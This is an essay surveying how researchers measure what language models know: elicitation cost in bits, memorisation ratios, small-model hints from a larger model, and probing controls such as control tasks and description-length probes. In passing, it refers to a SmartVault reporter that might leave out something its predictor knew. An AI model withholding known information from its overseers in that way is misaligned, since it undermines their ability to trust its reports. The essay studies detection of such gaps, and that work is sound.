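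Suppose the task is to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions perfectly, and the answers follow no pattern. Without a model, a program has to list the answers, which takes about 1,000 bits. If a 200-bit prompt makes a model answer them all correctly, the model contains about 800 bits of information about the task.

Measuring I would also help with the newly invented card game, which a model can play once its prompt includes the rules. If the questions use a fixed notation, a short program can apply the rules without a language model. Both complexities are then low and I is small, so the model is adaptable to the game but contains little information about it.

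No general method can compute these quantities. Proving that a program is the shortest that works requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell which of those will ever finish running. Any working program gives an upper bound on the complexity, but subtracting one upper bound from another gives no bound on the difference, so measuring I takes more than finding short programs. Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimate only C(T_δ | θ).

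### Turning prompts, examples and adapters into programs

Each program is a Python script that loads the model and answers test questions. For a prompting method, the script contains a compressed prompt and places it before every question. For a data method, it contains compressed training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering. For a parameter method, it contains the trained weights of an adapter such as LoRA and attaches them to the model. The program's length includes the script and the data it contains, but not the model or standard software libraries.

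Arithmetic coding uses the model's predictions to compress the prompts and examples. It stores a token to which the model gave probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The same hundred examples therefore take fewer bits with a model that predicts them better.

Before any adaptation, the three pre-trained models in the study (SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B) solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) brought Olmo3 32B to 72.2%. This was most of the gain, since a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one ImageNet photograph, brought it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B's score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations.

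Prompts generally gave the best results among the shortest programs, compressed examples among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest. Some updates that sound small are large when measured in bits. Liu and colleagues compressed the difference between a pre-trained and a fine-tuned model to about one bit per parameter, and took this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little information. For SmolLM3, one bit per parameter is about 3 billion bits. Storing the largest training set in the study and repeating the training takes only about 30 million bits, a hundredth as many.

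Repeating the training takes computation, but program length doesn't account for running time. A program that has to fine-tune a large model before it can answer anything may be shorter than one that attaches a finished adapter and answers immediately.

The exact length also depends on the programming language. In theory, changing the language changes the complexity by at most a constant. That constant hardly matters for a program of several gigabytes but could matter a lot for one of 545 bytes. Because library code doesn't count toward the length, someone could put a good prompt in a library and shorten the program to almost nothing.

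### What post-training does to the cost

Post-training is the further training that turns a raw pre-trained model into an assistant. Before post-training, Olmo3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. After it, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits had little effect on the score. Post-training cut the program length needed for strong performance by a factor of several hundred without changing the model's size.

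This post-training included the GSM8K training data, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the fall may therefore have happened because post-training had already put into the weights information that a program would otherwise have had to supply. A low cost after post-training shows that the finished model has the ability, but not whether the ability comes from pre-training.

The pre-trained version of SmolLM3 needed a program of about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes, before its score on GSM8K stopped rising. That is roughly enough to store all 3 billion of the model's parameters at 16 bits each. A program that long could contain a replacement model and never use the original, so its success at the last few problems is hardly evidence that the original model could solve them.

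### The effort of finding a procedure

Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the final program, not the procedure that produced it, even though they tried many settings of each method. Adding the bits needed to record which setting they chose would barely change their figures. Suppose someone tests a million prompts from a list on questions with known answers and keeps the best one. Recording which prompt they chose takes about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is about a million, and doubling the number of prompts adds one bit. Even a six-month search for a ten-word prompt would add almost nothing to the length of the final program.

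Different searches can also produce updates of the same size, such as 13 coefficients, so the parameter count doesn't distinguish between them. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) describes a search for TinyLoRA's coefficients by Bayesian optimisation, which tests some values, uses the scores to estimate which others look promising, and tests those next. For comparison, the paper also reports training the coefficients by reinforcement learning, with the learning rate set by a formula instead of by trying seven rates.

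Whether to include search effort depends on the purpose of the definition. Leaving it out is reasonable if the concern is that elicitation taught the model the answers, because 20 bits of selection cannot convey the answers to 1,000 unrelated questions. If the concern is misuse, search effort matters a great deal to the first person who looks for a working prompt, but much less to others once that person publishes the prompt.

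### Costs depend on the model and the method

David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in maths, needed a larger update for a maths dataset than the general model Qwen2.5-7B, though one might expect it to need a smaller one. They trained LoRA adapters, compressed them to various sizes, and looked for the smallest file that kept 90% of the improvement on examples outside the training set. That file took 1.03 bits per adapter parameter for the maths model and 0.41 for the general one. The two figures are not fully comparable, because each model had to keep 90% of its own improvement and the two may have improved by different amounts.

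The ranking of tasks by elicitation cost also changed between models. A dataset for tagging financial reports had the lowest cost of the three datasets on six of the seven models, but maths had a lower cost on Qwen2.5-7B. A claim such as "this ability takes two megabytes to elicit" is therefore incomplete unless it names the checkpoint, the exact saved version of the weights.

The training method can matter even more. When Morris and colleagues trained the same 13 parameters, the model reached 91% with reinforcement learning but 83% with training on worked solutions. With 120 parameters, it reached 95% and 84%, respectively. They estimate that training on solutions requires updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance. An investigator who knew only how to train on solutions would have overestimated the necessary number of parameters by the same factor. They hypothesize that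 training on solutions makes the model reproduce every detail, relevant or not, while a reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

Compression results vary in the same way. David and colleagues used two methods to compress one Mistral-7B adapter to about one bit per parameter. One version kept 86% of the improvement and the other kept only 3%, although the second was slightly closer numerically to the original adapter.

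In another experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with correct final answers but explanations taken from other problems. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. Compressing the adapter from this training raised accuracy to 82.9%, above its original level, so the model was much better at maths than its score with the full adapter suggested. Compression apparently weakened the harmful part of the update more than the useful part.

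Every measured cost is an upper bound on the model's true minimum, which makes comparisons between models risky. The best known program may take 5,000 bits for one model and 50,000 for another even though the second has the lower minimum, because nobody has yet found the right prompt for it. Showing that nobody can elicit a dangerous ability within a given budget requires a lower bound on the cost, and none of these experiments provides one.

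## How cheap is cheap enough

A measured cost gives a yes-or-no verdict about knowledge only once somebody has chosen a budget. The argument that every such choice is arbitrary has three premises:

1. Elicitation cost varies continuously, or in steps too small to matter, such as one more bit in a program or one more training example.
2. No point on this scale is special. If a model knows some facts when 1,000 bits are enough to elicit them, it would be strange to deny that it knows them when the job takes 1,001.
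3. A yes-or-no verdict needs a dividing line somewhere on the scale.

So any line separates cases that hardly differ, and someone could have drawn it a little higher or lower with equally good reason.

In the experiments, performance rose smoothly as researchers trained more parameters, which fits the first premise. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept the second premise, so they did not choose a single budget.

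Philosophers call this kind of argument a sorites, after the Greek word for a heap. Adding one grain of sand never seems to turn something into a heap, yet three grains clearly aren't a heap and a truckload is. Likewise, the argument shows that verdicts on cases in the middle are partly up to whoever makes them, but not that knowing and not knowing are the same. That is awkward if someone has to decide whether the SmartVault's reporter left out something the predictor knew.

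### Reporting the whole curve

One reply is to treat knowledge as a matter of degree and report the best known performance at every program length. Some comparisons then need no threshold. If one model outperforms another at every length, it has the ability to a greater degree. But if one model does better with a 1,000-bit program and the other with a million-bit program, the comparison still depends on which length is chosen.

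The height of a curve is also a poor measure of how much a model knows. Vergara-Browne and colleagues adapted a copy of Olmo3 7B with random weights, which had learned nothing. Its best score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the pre-trained version. But on IFEval, a test of following instructions, it reached 26.6%, over a third of the pre-trained version's 68.5%, presumably because some of the instructions are easy to satisfy by accident.

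Even with a curve, anyone deciding whether to release a model needs a cut-off. They can base it on the resources a misuser is likely to have, but that cut-off measures danger rather than knowledge.

### Looking for a gap

The second premise would be false in practice if abilities fell into two well-separated groups by the number of bits needed to elicit them. Suppose some take a few thousand bits and the rest take billions. The same abilities would then count as latent under any budget in the gap, so the exact choice wouldn't matter.

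Post-training greatly shortened the program that Olmo3 7B needed for GSM8K, which leaves something like a gap between the pre-trained and post-trained models. But checkpoints from between the two might well fill that gap. Within a single pre-trained model, performance tends to rise gradually over several orders of magnitude of program length.

Even a clear gap in elicitation costs would show only that some things are cheap to elicit and others expensive. The newly invented card game would be in the cheap group, along with everything the model learned in training, because a model can play it as soon as its prompt includes the rules.

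### Comparing with the cost without the model

A more promising reply is to compare the number of bits needed to elicit answers from the model with the number needed to supply them without it. The difference is the information that the model contributes, and it has a natural zero. If elicitation takes as many bits as writing the answers down, it gives no evidence that the model contributed anything.

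The need for a comparison is clearest with a single fact. Suppose the question is whether a certain bridge opened before 1900. One prompt tells the model to answer "yes" and another tells it to answer "no". One of them will produce the right answer whatever the model has learned, and choosing between them takes one bit, not counting the wording they share. Any budget that allows a short prompt would therefore imply that every model able to follow the instruction knows the answer. Writing the answer down without a model also takes one bit, so the difference between the two methods is zero.

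A budget is therefore useless for an isolated yes-or-no fact. As the number of facts grows, supplying the answers takes more information, until a short prompt can't contain them all.

Take 1,000 independent yes-or-no facts, with "yes" and "no" equally likely for each. Listing all the answers takes 1,000 bits. Getting 90% of them right takes fewer, but not as few as one might think. The obvious method is to list 800 answers and guess the other 200, which takes 800 bits and gets about 900 right. The best possible code needs only about

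1,000 × (1 − H(0.1)) ≈ 531 bits,

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the binary entropy, and H(0.1) ≈ 0.469.

There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answer keys, and any given sheet of answers has at most 100 errors against no more than about 2⁴⁶⁹ of them. Having a good enough sheet for every key therefore requires at least 2⁵³¹ sheets, and it takes at least 531 bits to specify which sheet to use.

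Now suppose a 200-bit prompt makes a model answer 90% of the questions correctly. There are 2²⁰⁰ such prompts, and together their answers can reach 90% on at most 2⁶⁶⁹ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answer keys. If the model had no information about the facts, the chance that any of these prompts would work would be at most 1 in 2³³¹. So at least about 331 of the 531 bits came from the model. This holds even if someone used the answer key to choose the prompt, because the prompt can reveal at most 200 bits about the key, and the calculation already subtracts them.

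The same calculation shows when a test is too weak. Specifying the 1,000 answers with 75% accuracy takes only about 189 bits without a model, so a 200-bit prompt that reaches 75% is no evidence of knowledge. If a 200-bit prompt reaches 90% accuracy, the test must cover at least 377 facts to show that the model contributed anything.

Both assumptions about the facts matter. If 90% of the answers are "no", a very short program that always answers "no" is 90% accurate. If the answers follow a rule, a short program may be able to produce them. For realistic tasks such as school maths, nobody knows the cost of doing the task without a model, which is why Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not make this comparison.

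The comparison answers part of the vagueness argument, because whether the model contributed anything doesn't depend on a budget. Above zero, knowledge is still a matter of degree. If the prompt took 530 bits, the model would have contributed at least one bit, but nobody would conclude from this that it knew 1,000 facts. The 331-bit figure also doesn't show which facts the model knows. The model could know about 415 of them perfectly and nothing about the rest, because an efficient 200-bit code could supply enough of the remaining answers to reach 90% overall.

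### Texts longer than their prompts

A long text contains many bits, so researchers can apply a similar comparison to one text at a time. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, define the adversarial compression ratio of a text as

number of tokens in the text / number of tokens in the shortest prompt that makes the model output exactly that text.

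Under the compression-ratio definition, a text from the training data counts as memorised if a prompt shorter than the text can elicit it, so that the ratio of text length to prompt length is above 1. This seems a natural threshold, since a prompt as long as the text could simply contain it.

No one can check every prompt, so an algorithm searches for short ones by repeatedly swapping tokens to make the target text more likely. It starts with five tokens, removes one after each success and adds five after each failure. The resulting prompts are often gibberish. With Pythia-1.4B, a small language model whose training data are public, the search found a prompt shorter than the text for 47% of 100 famous quotations and for 11% of paraphrases of them. It found none for random strings of tokens or for sentences from news articles published after the model's training.

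These results are what one would hope for, but a ratio above 1 doesn't always indicate memorisation. The prompt "count from 1 to 1000" gives a very high ratio, although the model could produce the numbers without having memorised that sequence. Schwarzschild and colleagues treat such cases as a grey area outside their purpose, which is mainly to judge copying of creative works. They also allow other thresholds, such as the ratio an ordinary compression program achieves on the same text. With that threshold, far fewer texts count as memorised.

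Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) found a counterexample in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They tested the method on Llama 2 13B with a remark Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. A 22-token prompt elicited the 23-token remark, giving a ratio of 1.05. The ratio was 1.21 for Wayne Gretzky's "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", which the model may well have memorised.

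The Brunson prompt contained several of the remark's own words, including "allowed", "worst", "think" and "scenario", which the definition permits. However, Cooper and colleagues relaxed the test of success from an exact output to a geometric mean probability of at least 0.9 per token, because the published code often reported successes that failed when the model generated text. Over 23 tokens, the relaxed test guarantees only about a 9% chance of producing the whole remark. The counterexample therefore doesn't strictly meet the original definition, but it shows how close a ratio of 1 is to a prompt that gives the text away.

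The underlying problem is that tokens measure information poorly. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so a free choice of 22 tokens can convey up to about 330 bits. Ordinary English needs far fewer bits per token, because much of it is predictable. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a general language model to compress chat conversations to 18% of their raw size. At that rate, Brunson's remark would take about 62 bits, or somewhat more, because short texts compress less well. The 22-token prompt could therefore hold the whole remark several times over. The ratio would be meaningless if people could also use trained vectors as prompts. Kuratov and colleagues stored over a thousand tokens in one vector, so even random words would count as memorised.

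Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object that limiting the length of the prompt cannot separate memorisation from generalisation. A model that can do arithmetic might answer "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" with the correct 31 digits without ever having seen them. Their alternative is to count the bits that a model saves compared with a reference model:

bits memorised = log₂ max(p, r) − log₂ r,

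where p is the probability that the model gives the text and r is the probability that the reference gives it. If r is 2⁻⁸⁰ and p is 2⁻³⁰, the model has memorised 50 bits of the text. If the reference can also do the arithmetic, the saving on 2¹⁰⁰ is close to zero. This is the comparison with the cost without the model, except that another model stands in for no model at all. The result depends on the choice of reference, and a reference that has memorised the same text will hide the memorisation.

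### A threshold from unseen text

Cooper and colleagues use other texts as their baseline instead of another model. They measure the probability that a model continues a passage exactly as its source does, and compare this with the probabilities for similar passages written after the model was trained. The model cannot have memorised those passages, so their probabilities show how likely an exact continuation can be through ordinary predictability alone.

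For Llama 3.1 70B and *The Da Vinci Code*, the comparison text was a recent book by the same author. Excluding quotations from older works, no 50-token passage in that book had a probability above 10⁻²¹ given the 50 tokens before it. That probability corresponds to about 70 bits, so a 50-token passage of *The Da Vinci Code* counts as memorised if the model can encode it in fewer than 70 bits. Such passages cover 68.5% of the novel.

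There is a reason for this threshold, but the probabilities don't fall into two separate groups on either side of it. When Cooper and colleagues required probabilities 100,000 times higher, the share of the book that qualified fell to 55.6%, so about an eighth of the book had passed the original threshold by less than that factor. The threshold also varied with the comparison book, from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹ across four pairs.

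Much of what passes this test would take an enormous number of samples to elicit. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ needs about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing at least once, which at a thousand attempts per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Only 12.3% of the book can be elicited within 100,000 attempts. Cooper and colleagues therefore distinguish "memorised" text from "extractably memorised" text, which the model must also be able to reproduce within a realistic number of attempts.

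This distinction complicates a cost-based definition. Someone who has the book can compute a passage's probability by running it through the model once, but someone without the book may never extract the passage. Obtaining the information from the model can cost more than 10²⁰ times as much as showing that the model has it.

### Ten bits from a stronger model

If a few bits could give a model answers that it lacked, then eliciting an answer with a few bits would be poor evidence that the model knew it. Rinberg and colleagues seem to have found such a case with two of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, the small Haiku and the large Opus. Haiku attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, Opus answers them, and Haiku tries again. Haiku therefore receives only ten bits from Opus, one for each answer. On problems that Opus had solved and Haiku had not, this corrected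 between 7% and 72% of Haiku's answers, depending on the set of problems.

Most of that improvement needed no help from Opus. As a control, Haiku answered its own questions:

| Problems | Number | Corrected, Haiku answering | Corrected, Opus answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
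| GPQA (science, multiple choice) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| MBPP (programming) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

Opus's answers added about two percentage points on average across the eight sets. The 72% comes from only twelve problems, and Haiku alone corrected two-thirds of those. In many of these cases, therefore, Haiku had the ability to solve the problem and did so with more computation after failing once.

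Opus may also have seen the correct answers in these runs; the paper is inconsistent on this point. In a variant where Opus worked from its own solutions and a judge could end the exchange early, the average across all the problems Haiku had failed was 22.0% with Opus and 21.9% without.

When Opus also wrote the questions, the figure for programming rose to 51.5%. But Haiku could not reconstruct those questions by itself, and a good question can be a hint, so the information Haiku received was no longer limited to ten bits.

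Even where Opus's answers did help, they don't undermine the comparison with the cost of solving the problems without the model. Rinberg and colleagues compare the ten bits with Opus's full written solution, which typically takes thousands. On most of these sets, though, Haiku only had to get the final answer right. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so ten bits are enough to state any of them. As Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge, a four-way multiple-choice answer takes only two. Each problem also needs its own ten bits, so a thousand problems would take 10,000 bits. The single-fact problem therefore applies here too, although the answers are slightly longer.

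A small model that couldn't calculate the first five decimal places of √17 could still find them with seventeen yes-or-no questions, although Rinberg and colleagues suggest that no series of such questions would help. There are 100,000 possibilities, and the model could halve them each time by asking whether the digits are above some number. It would then have the right answer without having known any of it. The comparison handles this correctly, because writing the digits down also takes seventeen bits, so the model's contribution is zero.

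Whether a model counts as having latent knowledge depends on the task. In one AIME problem, Haiku had treated a coefficient as free to vary. Opus's answers ruled this out, and Haiku then reached the correct total of 738. If the task is only to state that number, ten bits could have conveyed it without Haiku. But a full derivation takes far more than ten bits, and Haiku, which already had most of the method, supplied nearly all of it.

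## Control tasks and baselines: was the fact found or taught?

A series of questions can teach someone an answer as well as draw out one they already knew. The best-known example is Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates claims to elicit a geometric fact from a slave boy who has never studied geometry. He draws a square with sides of two feet and asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet, which would give four times the area, and then three feet, which would give nine square feet instead of eight. Then he admits he doesn't know. Socrates draws a diagonal across the original square and asks some short questions about it, and the boy agrees that a square built on the diagonal has twice the area.

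Socrates says that he is "not teaching the boy anything, but only asking him questions". Since nobody else had taught the boy geometry, he concludes that the boy's soul must always have had the knowledge. But Socrates drew the diagonal himself, which was the hard part, and the boy could answer most of the questions about it with "yes" or a small number. The boy may have needed only his ability to count and follow an argument.

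Someone who trains a probe on a network has the same problem, because the right answer may have come from the network or from training the probe. Socrates could have tested his claim by asking equally leading questions in support of a false result, to see whether the boy would accept that too. He could also have put the same questions to someone who couldn't count, or asked the boy for a different result without hints. Researchers run similar tests on models by changing the labels, the network or the facts.

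### What each control can rule out

Changing the labels means training the same probe on arbitrary answers, which the model cannot have learned. If the probe does about as well on these, its success on the real answers doesn't show that the model had learned them. Failure on the arbitrary answers doesn't show this either, because real answers often follow rules, and a rule can be much easier for the probe to learn than a list. For example, a probe that cannot memorise a thousand random labels might still learn from its training examples that words ending in "-ly" are usually adverbs.

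Controls that change the network usually repeat the procedure on one with random weights. If accuracy stays the same, the procedure didn't need anything the original network learned in training. If accuracy falls, training contributed something, but not necessarily the fact in question. The SmartVault's predictor would represent doors, cameras and movement much better than a random network would. A probe could learn to detect tampering from those representations even if the predictor had never detected it.

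One control is to train on some facts and test on others. If the facts are independent, like the birthdays of unrelated people, the training examples cannot reveal the test answers. The honesty fine-tuning of the Qwen3 models used this control. It fails if the facts follow a rule that training could teach, as sums do. It also fails if the elicitation tool already contains the test facts, which is a serious risk when the tool is itself a language model.

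### Arbitrary labels for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed the control that changes the labels. They studied ELMo, a language model that turns each word into a list of numbers that also depends on the surrounding words. They trained probes on about 40,000 sentences to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun or adjective.

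For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word, with roughly the same tag frequencies as in real English. If "dog" happened to become a preposition, it counted as a preposition in every sentence. ELMo cannot have learned such a tag, so the probe has to identify the word from its activations and memorise the tag. For words that never appeared in training, it can only guess. Hewitt and Liang then define

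selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A more accurate probe can be less selective. Suppose every word is used as a noun or a verb, equally often. Each word's activations contain a code that identifies the word and a number that is positive for nouns and negative for verbs, with a 5% error rate. Probe A can use only the number. It gets 95% of the real labels right but only about 50% of control labels, which are assigned to each word by a coin flip. Its selectivity is the difference, 45 percentage points. Probe B memorises a label for each code and guesses when a word is new. If 96% of the words in the test also appeared in training, it gets those control labels right and half of the rest, for a total of 98%. On the real task it might get 97%, because words like "love" can be either a noun or a verb, so its selectivity is −1 percentage point. Probe B is more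 accurate on the real task, but it would do just as well if the noun-verb number were deleted from the activations.

The real probes differed in a similar way. A linear probe takes weighted sums of the activations, while a multilayer probe first passes them through one or more hidden layers, so it can learn more complicated functions.

| Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
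| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear one on real tags, but it was far better at memorising arbitrary ones. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units made it much more selective while barely reducing its accuracy. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly setting some of their values to zero during training, did not reliably improve selectivity. Training on fewer sentences did improve it for part-of-speech tags, which suggests that the real tags took fewer examples to learn than the arbitrary ones.

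Selectivity doesn't measure the share of a probe's answers that came from the model. The linear probe may have taken nearly all its correct tags from grammatical information in ELMo, even though it could also have memorised many arbitrary ones. Selectivity figures also aren't comparable between tasks. When probes had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, a multilayer probe got 92.3% right on the real task and 93.0% on the control. But this control used only three possible rules for each word, attaching it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last, so there was much less to memorise than with 45 tags.

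Hewitt and Liang also tested a version of ELMo that kept the trained vectors for individual words but had random weights in the layers that combine them with their context. A multilayer probe identified parts of speech with 97.1% accuracy on this network and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 1.6 on the random network and 8.8 on ELMo. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe relied more on recognising individual words when it read the random network, and more on something ELMo had learned when it read the trained one. A random network can therefore match a trained network's accuracy even if the trained network has information about parts of speech, because the probe can get the same answers in a different way.

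### Is memorising a fault?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the best possible solution to this control task is a lookup table, like probe B, so choosing the most selective probe favours probes that are bad at memorising. They question why memorisation should be penalised, since people have to learn words one by one and memorising them is an important part of knowing a language. They also point out that the control task hardly resembles real language, because it removes all ambiguity by giving a word such as "love" the same tag everywhere.

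Their more fundamental objection is that, in terms of information, extracting a property from activations and learning to predict it are the same thing. If T is the tag and R the activations, the information that R carries about T is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag and H(T | R) is what remains once the activations are known. Any probe's prediction error gives an upper limit on that remaining uncertainty. The most accurate probe gives the tightest limit, so Pimentel and colleagues would always use it, however complicated it is.

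This is a good way to estimate how much information is present, but it cannot show whether the network or the probe computed the tag. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, because on their account a perfect probe would measure only how well the sentence determines the tag and would reveal nothing about the network. They conclude that researchers need a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction".

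Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a language model, with word vectors that ignore context. BERT's activations should carry at least as much information as the word vectors, because in principle one can recover the word itself from them. Yet BERT did better on part-of-speech tags in only five of eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative results to probes that had too little data to recover everything the activations contained. Their attempt to measure total information therefore partly measured how easy that information was to extract.

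It matters whether the model or the probe does the memorising. If a model memorised the capital of every country during training, it knows them. In a control task, the probe does the memorising, and a high score shows that it could have memorised the real answers too. The objection is a good reason not to aim for maximum selectivity, but the control is still useful as a warning.

A further difficulty is that the control score does not depend on the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, trained a sequence of vectors, called a prefix, to make the language model GPT-2 output part-of-speech tags itself. They compared this with ordinary probes, and repeated everything on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights:

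| Method | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, arbitrary tags | Random weights, real tags | Random weights, arbitrary tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

The two controls give conflicting results for the prefix. With random weights, the prefix did barely better than always guessing the most common tag, so it seems to have learned almost nothing by itself. But with the trained GPT-2, it was the best of the three at learning arbitrary tags, which makes it the least selective. Its score on arbitrary tags fell from 74.5% to 7.7% with random weights, so that score depends on GPT-2's training as well as on what the probe can learn.

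Li, Cotterell and Sachan favour the prefix and treat this result as a flaw in control tasks. It also exposes a limit of using random networks as baselines. A trained language model picks up new associations easily, and a prefix that works through all its layers can use that ability. A random network is hard to teach, so a prefix's failure on one is weak evidence of how much the same prefix could teach a trained model. The 74.5% is direct evidence that the prefix could teach GPT-2 many tags it had never learned.

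### Scoring the effort of extraction

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of effort. Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, while Bob has only the activations. The score is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to recover all the labels.

In their online code, Alice sends the first small block of labels without any prediction, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block. Alice uses her probe's predictions to compress the next block, in which a label with predicted probability p takes −log₂ p bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is

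bits = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activations, probe trained on earlier blocks),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and the sum covers all later ones.

Two probes can end up equally accurate on the same 1,000 yes-or-no labels but learn at different speeds. For example, one might give the right label a probability of 90% after 100 examples, while the other needs 800. Each label takes one bit to encode before that point and −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.152 bits after it. The first probe therefore needs about 100 + 900 × 0.152 = 237 bits and the second about 800 + 200 × 0.152 = 830, a difference that their final accuracy doesn't show.

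Voita and Titov also used a code in which Alice sends the probe's weights, so a more complicated probe makes the message longer. The results agreed with those of the online code. So if a probe learns from little data, or is simple to describe, that is evidence that the labels have a strong pattern in the activations.

They applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's first layer, a large multilayer probe reached 97.5% accuracy on real tags and 91.9% on arbitrary ones. The online code took about 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the arbitrary ones. On ELMo's word vectors without context, the probe was more accurate on the arbitrary tags, at 96.3% against 93.7%, but the real tags still took fewer bits, 173 kilobits against 302. Probe size affected these bit counts much less than it affected accuracy, so researchers don't have to search for a selective probe first.

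Measuring the bits needed to transmit the labels comes close to a cost-based definition of knowledge, with the bits as the cost. But a short code shows only that a probe can learn the pattern quickly, not that the network had already computed it. For example, a probe might quickly learn to detect whether a sentence contains the word "not" even from a network with random weights, as long as that network preserves the words. The bit count therefore needs to be compared with the count for a random network or for the input itself.

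### Controls in current research

These methods are still in use. Barez and colleagues include control-task baselines among their standards for probing research and recommend comparisons with random representations. They cite a finding that a complicated enough mapping can make even a randomly initialised network appear to implement a chosen algorithm. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes description-length probes.

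Newer controls often target a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) saved a model's activations at each point in its step-by-step reasoning. They inserted each saved state into a new run in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. Linear probes learned to predict success from the state alone. But states from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by estimating how far along a state was.

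To test for this, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the real labels among states at the same position in the reasoning. Position still predicted success as well as before, but nothing else did. Across 25 tasks, probes trained on the real labels for Llama 3.1 8B ranked a random successful state above a random failed one 84% of the time, compared with 55% for probes trained on the shuffled labels and 50% for guessing. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 80% and 53%. No probe was tested on a question from its training data, and probes trained on one task usually did better than chance on others.

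Position therefore explains little of the result, but question difficulty might explain more. States at the same position come from different questions, so a probe that detected easy questions would also beat this control, even if it could not detect whether a given state contained the information the model needed to answer.

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, tested their probes on new topics and against text-only baselines instead. The probes read a model's activations just before it answered a request, and predicted whether the request needed outside information, whether it needed calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something in the world, as booking a flight does. They trained the probes on 1,600 requests and tested them on 920 others, some from subject areas or benchmarks excluded from some or all of the training data. Across four models,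 the probes got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests. Classifiers that saw only the text were right for 83% to 86%, so most of the probes' accuracy did not require the models' activations.

The difference was larger on 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentioned a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need to look up live inventory, but the number needed was already in the request. The probes got 58% to 62% of these requests completely right, and the text-only classifiers got 36% to 39%. This is better evidence that the probes used something the models had computed.

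When Choo and colleagues asked the models to classify the 920 requests in words, they got only 54% to 69% completely right. The gap between the probes' results and these answers may partly reflect what the probes learned in training, rather than knowledge that the models had but couldn't express. The probes had learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models got written definitions and four examples. The labels also followed conventions that the probes could learn from the labelled requests. "Find a hotel", for instance, counted as changing nothing even if the user meant to book one. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts or training might elicit better answers from the models.

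### When the probe is itself a language model

An ordinary probe can output only the labels it was trained on. Newer tools insert activations from the model under study, the target, into a second language model, the explainer, which answers questions about them in ordinary words. When the explainer is a copy of the target, Patchscopes uses it without further training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) instead fine-tunes the explainer on questions and answers about activations.

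Such an explainer has extensive knowledge of its own. If it correctly names the currency of a country that the target was reading about, the answer may have come from the target's knowledge, or the activations may have revealed only the country's name and the explainer supplied the currency itself. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested these possibilities on models with about 8 billion parameters.

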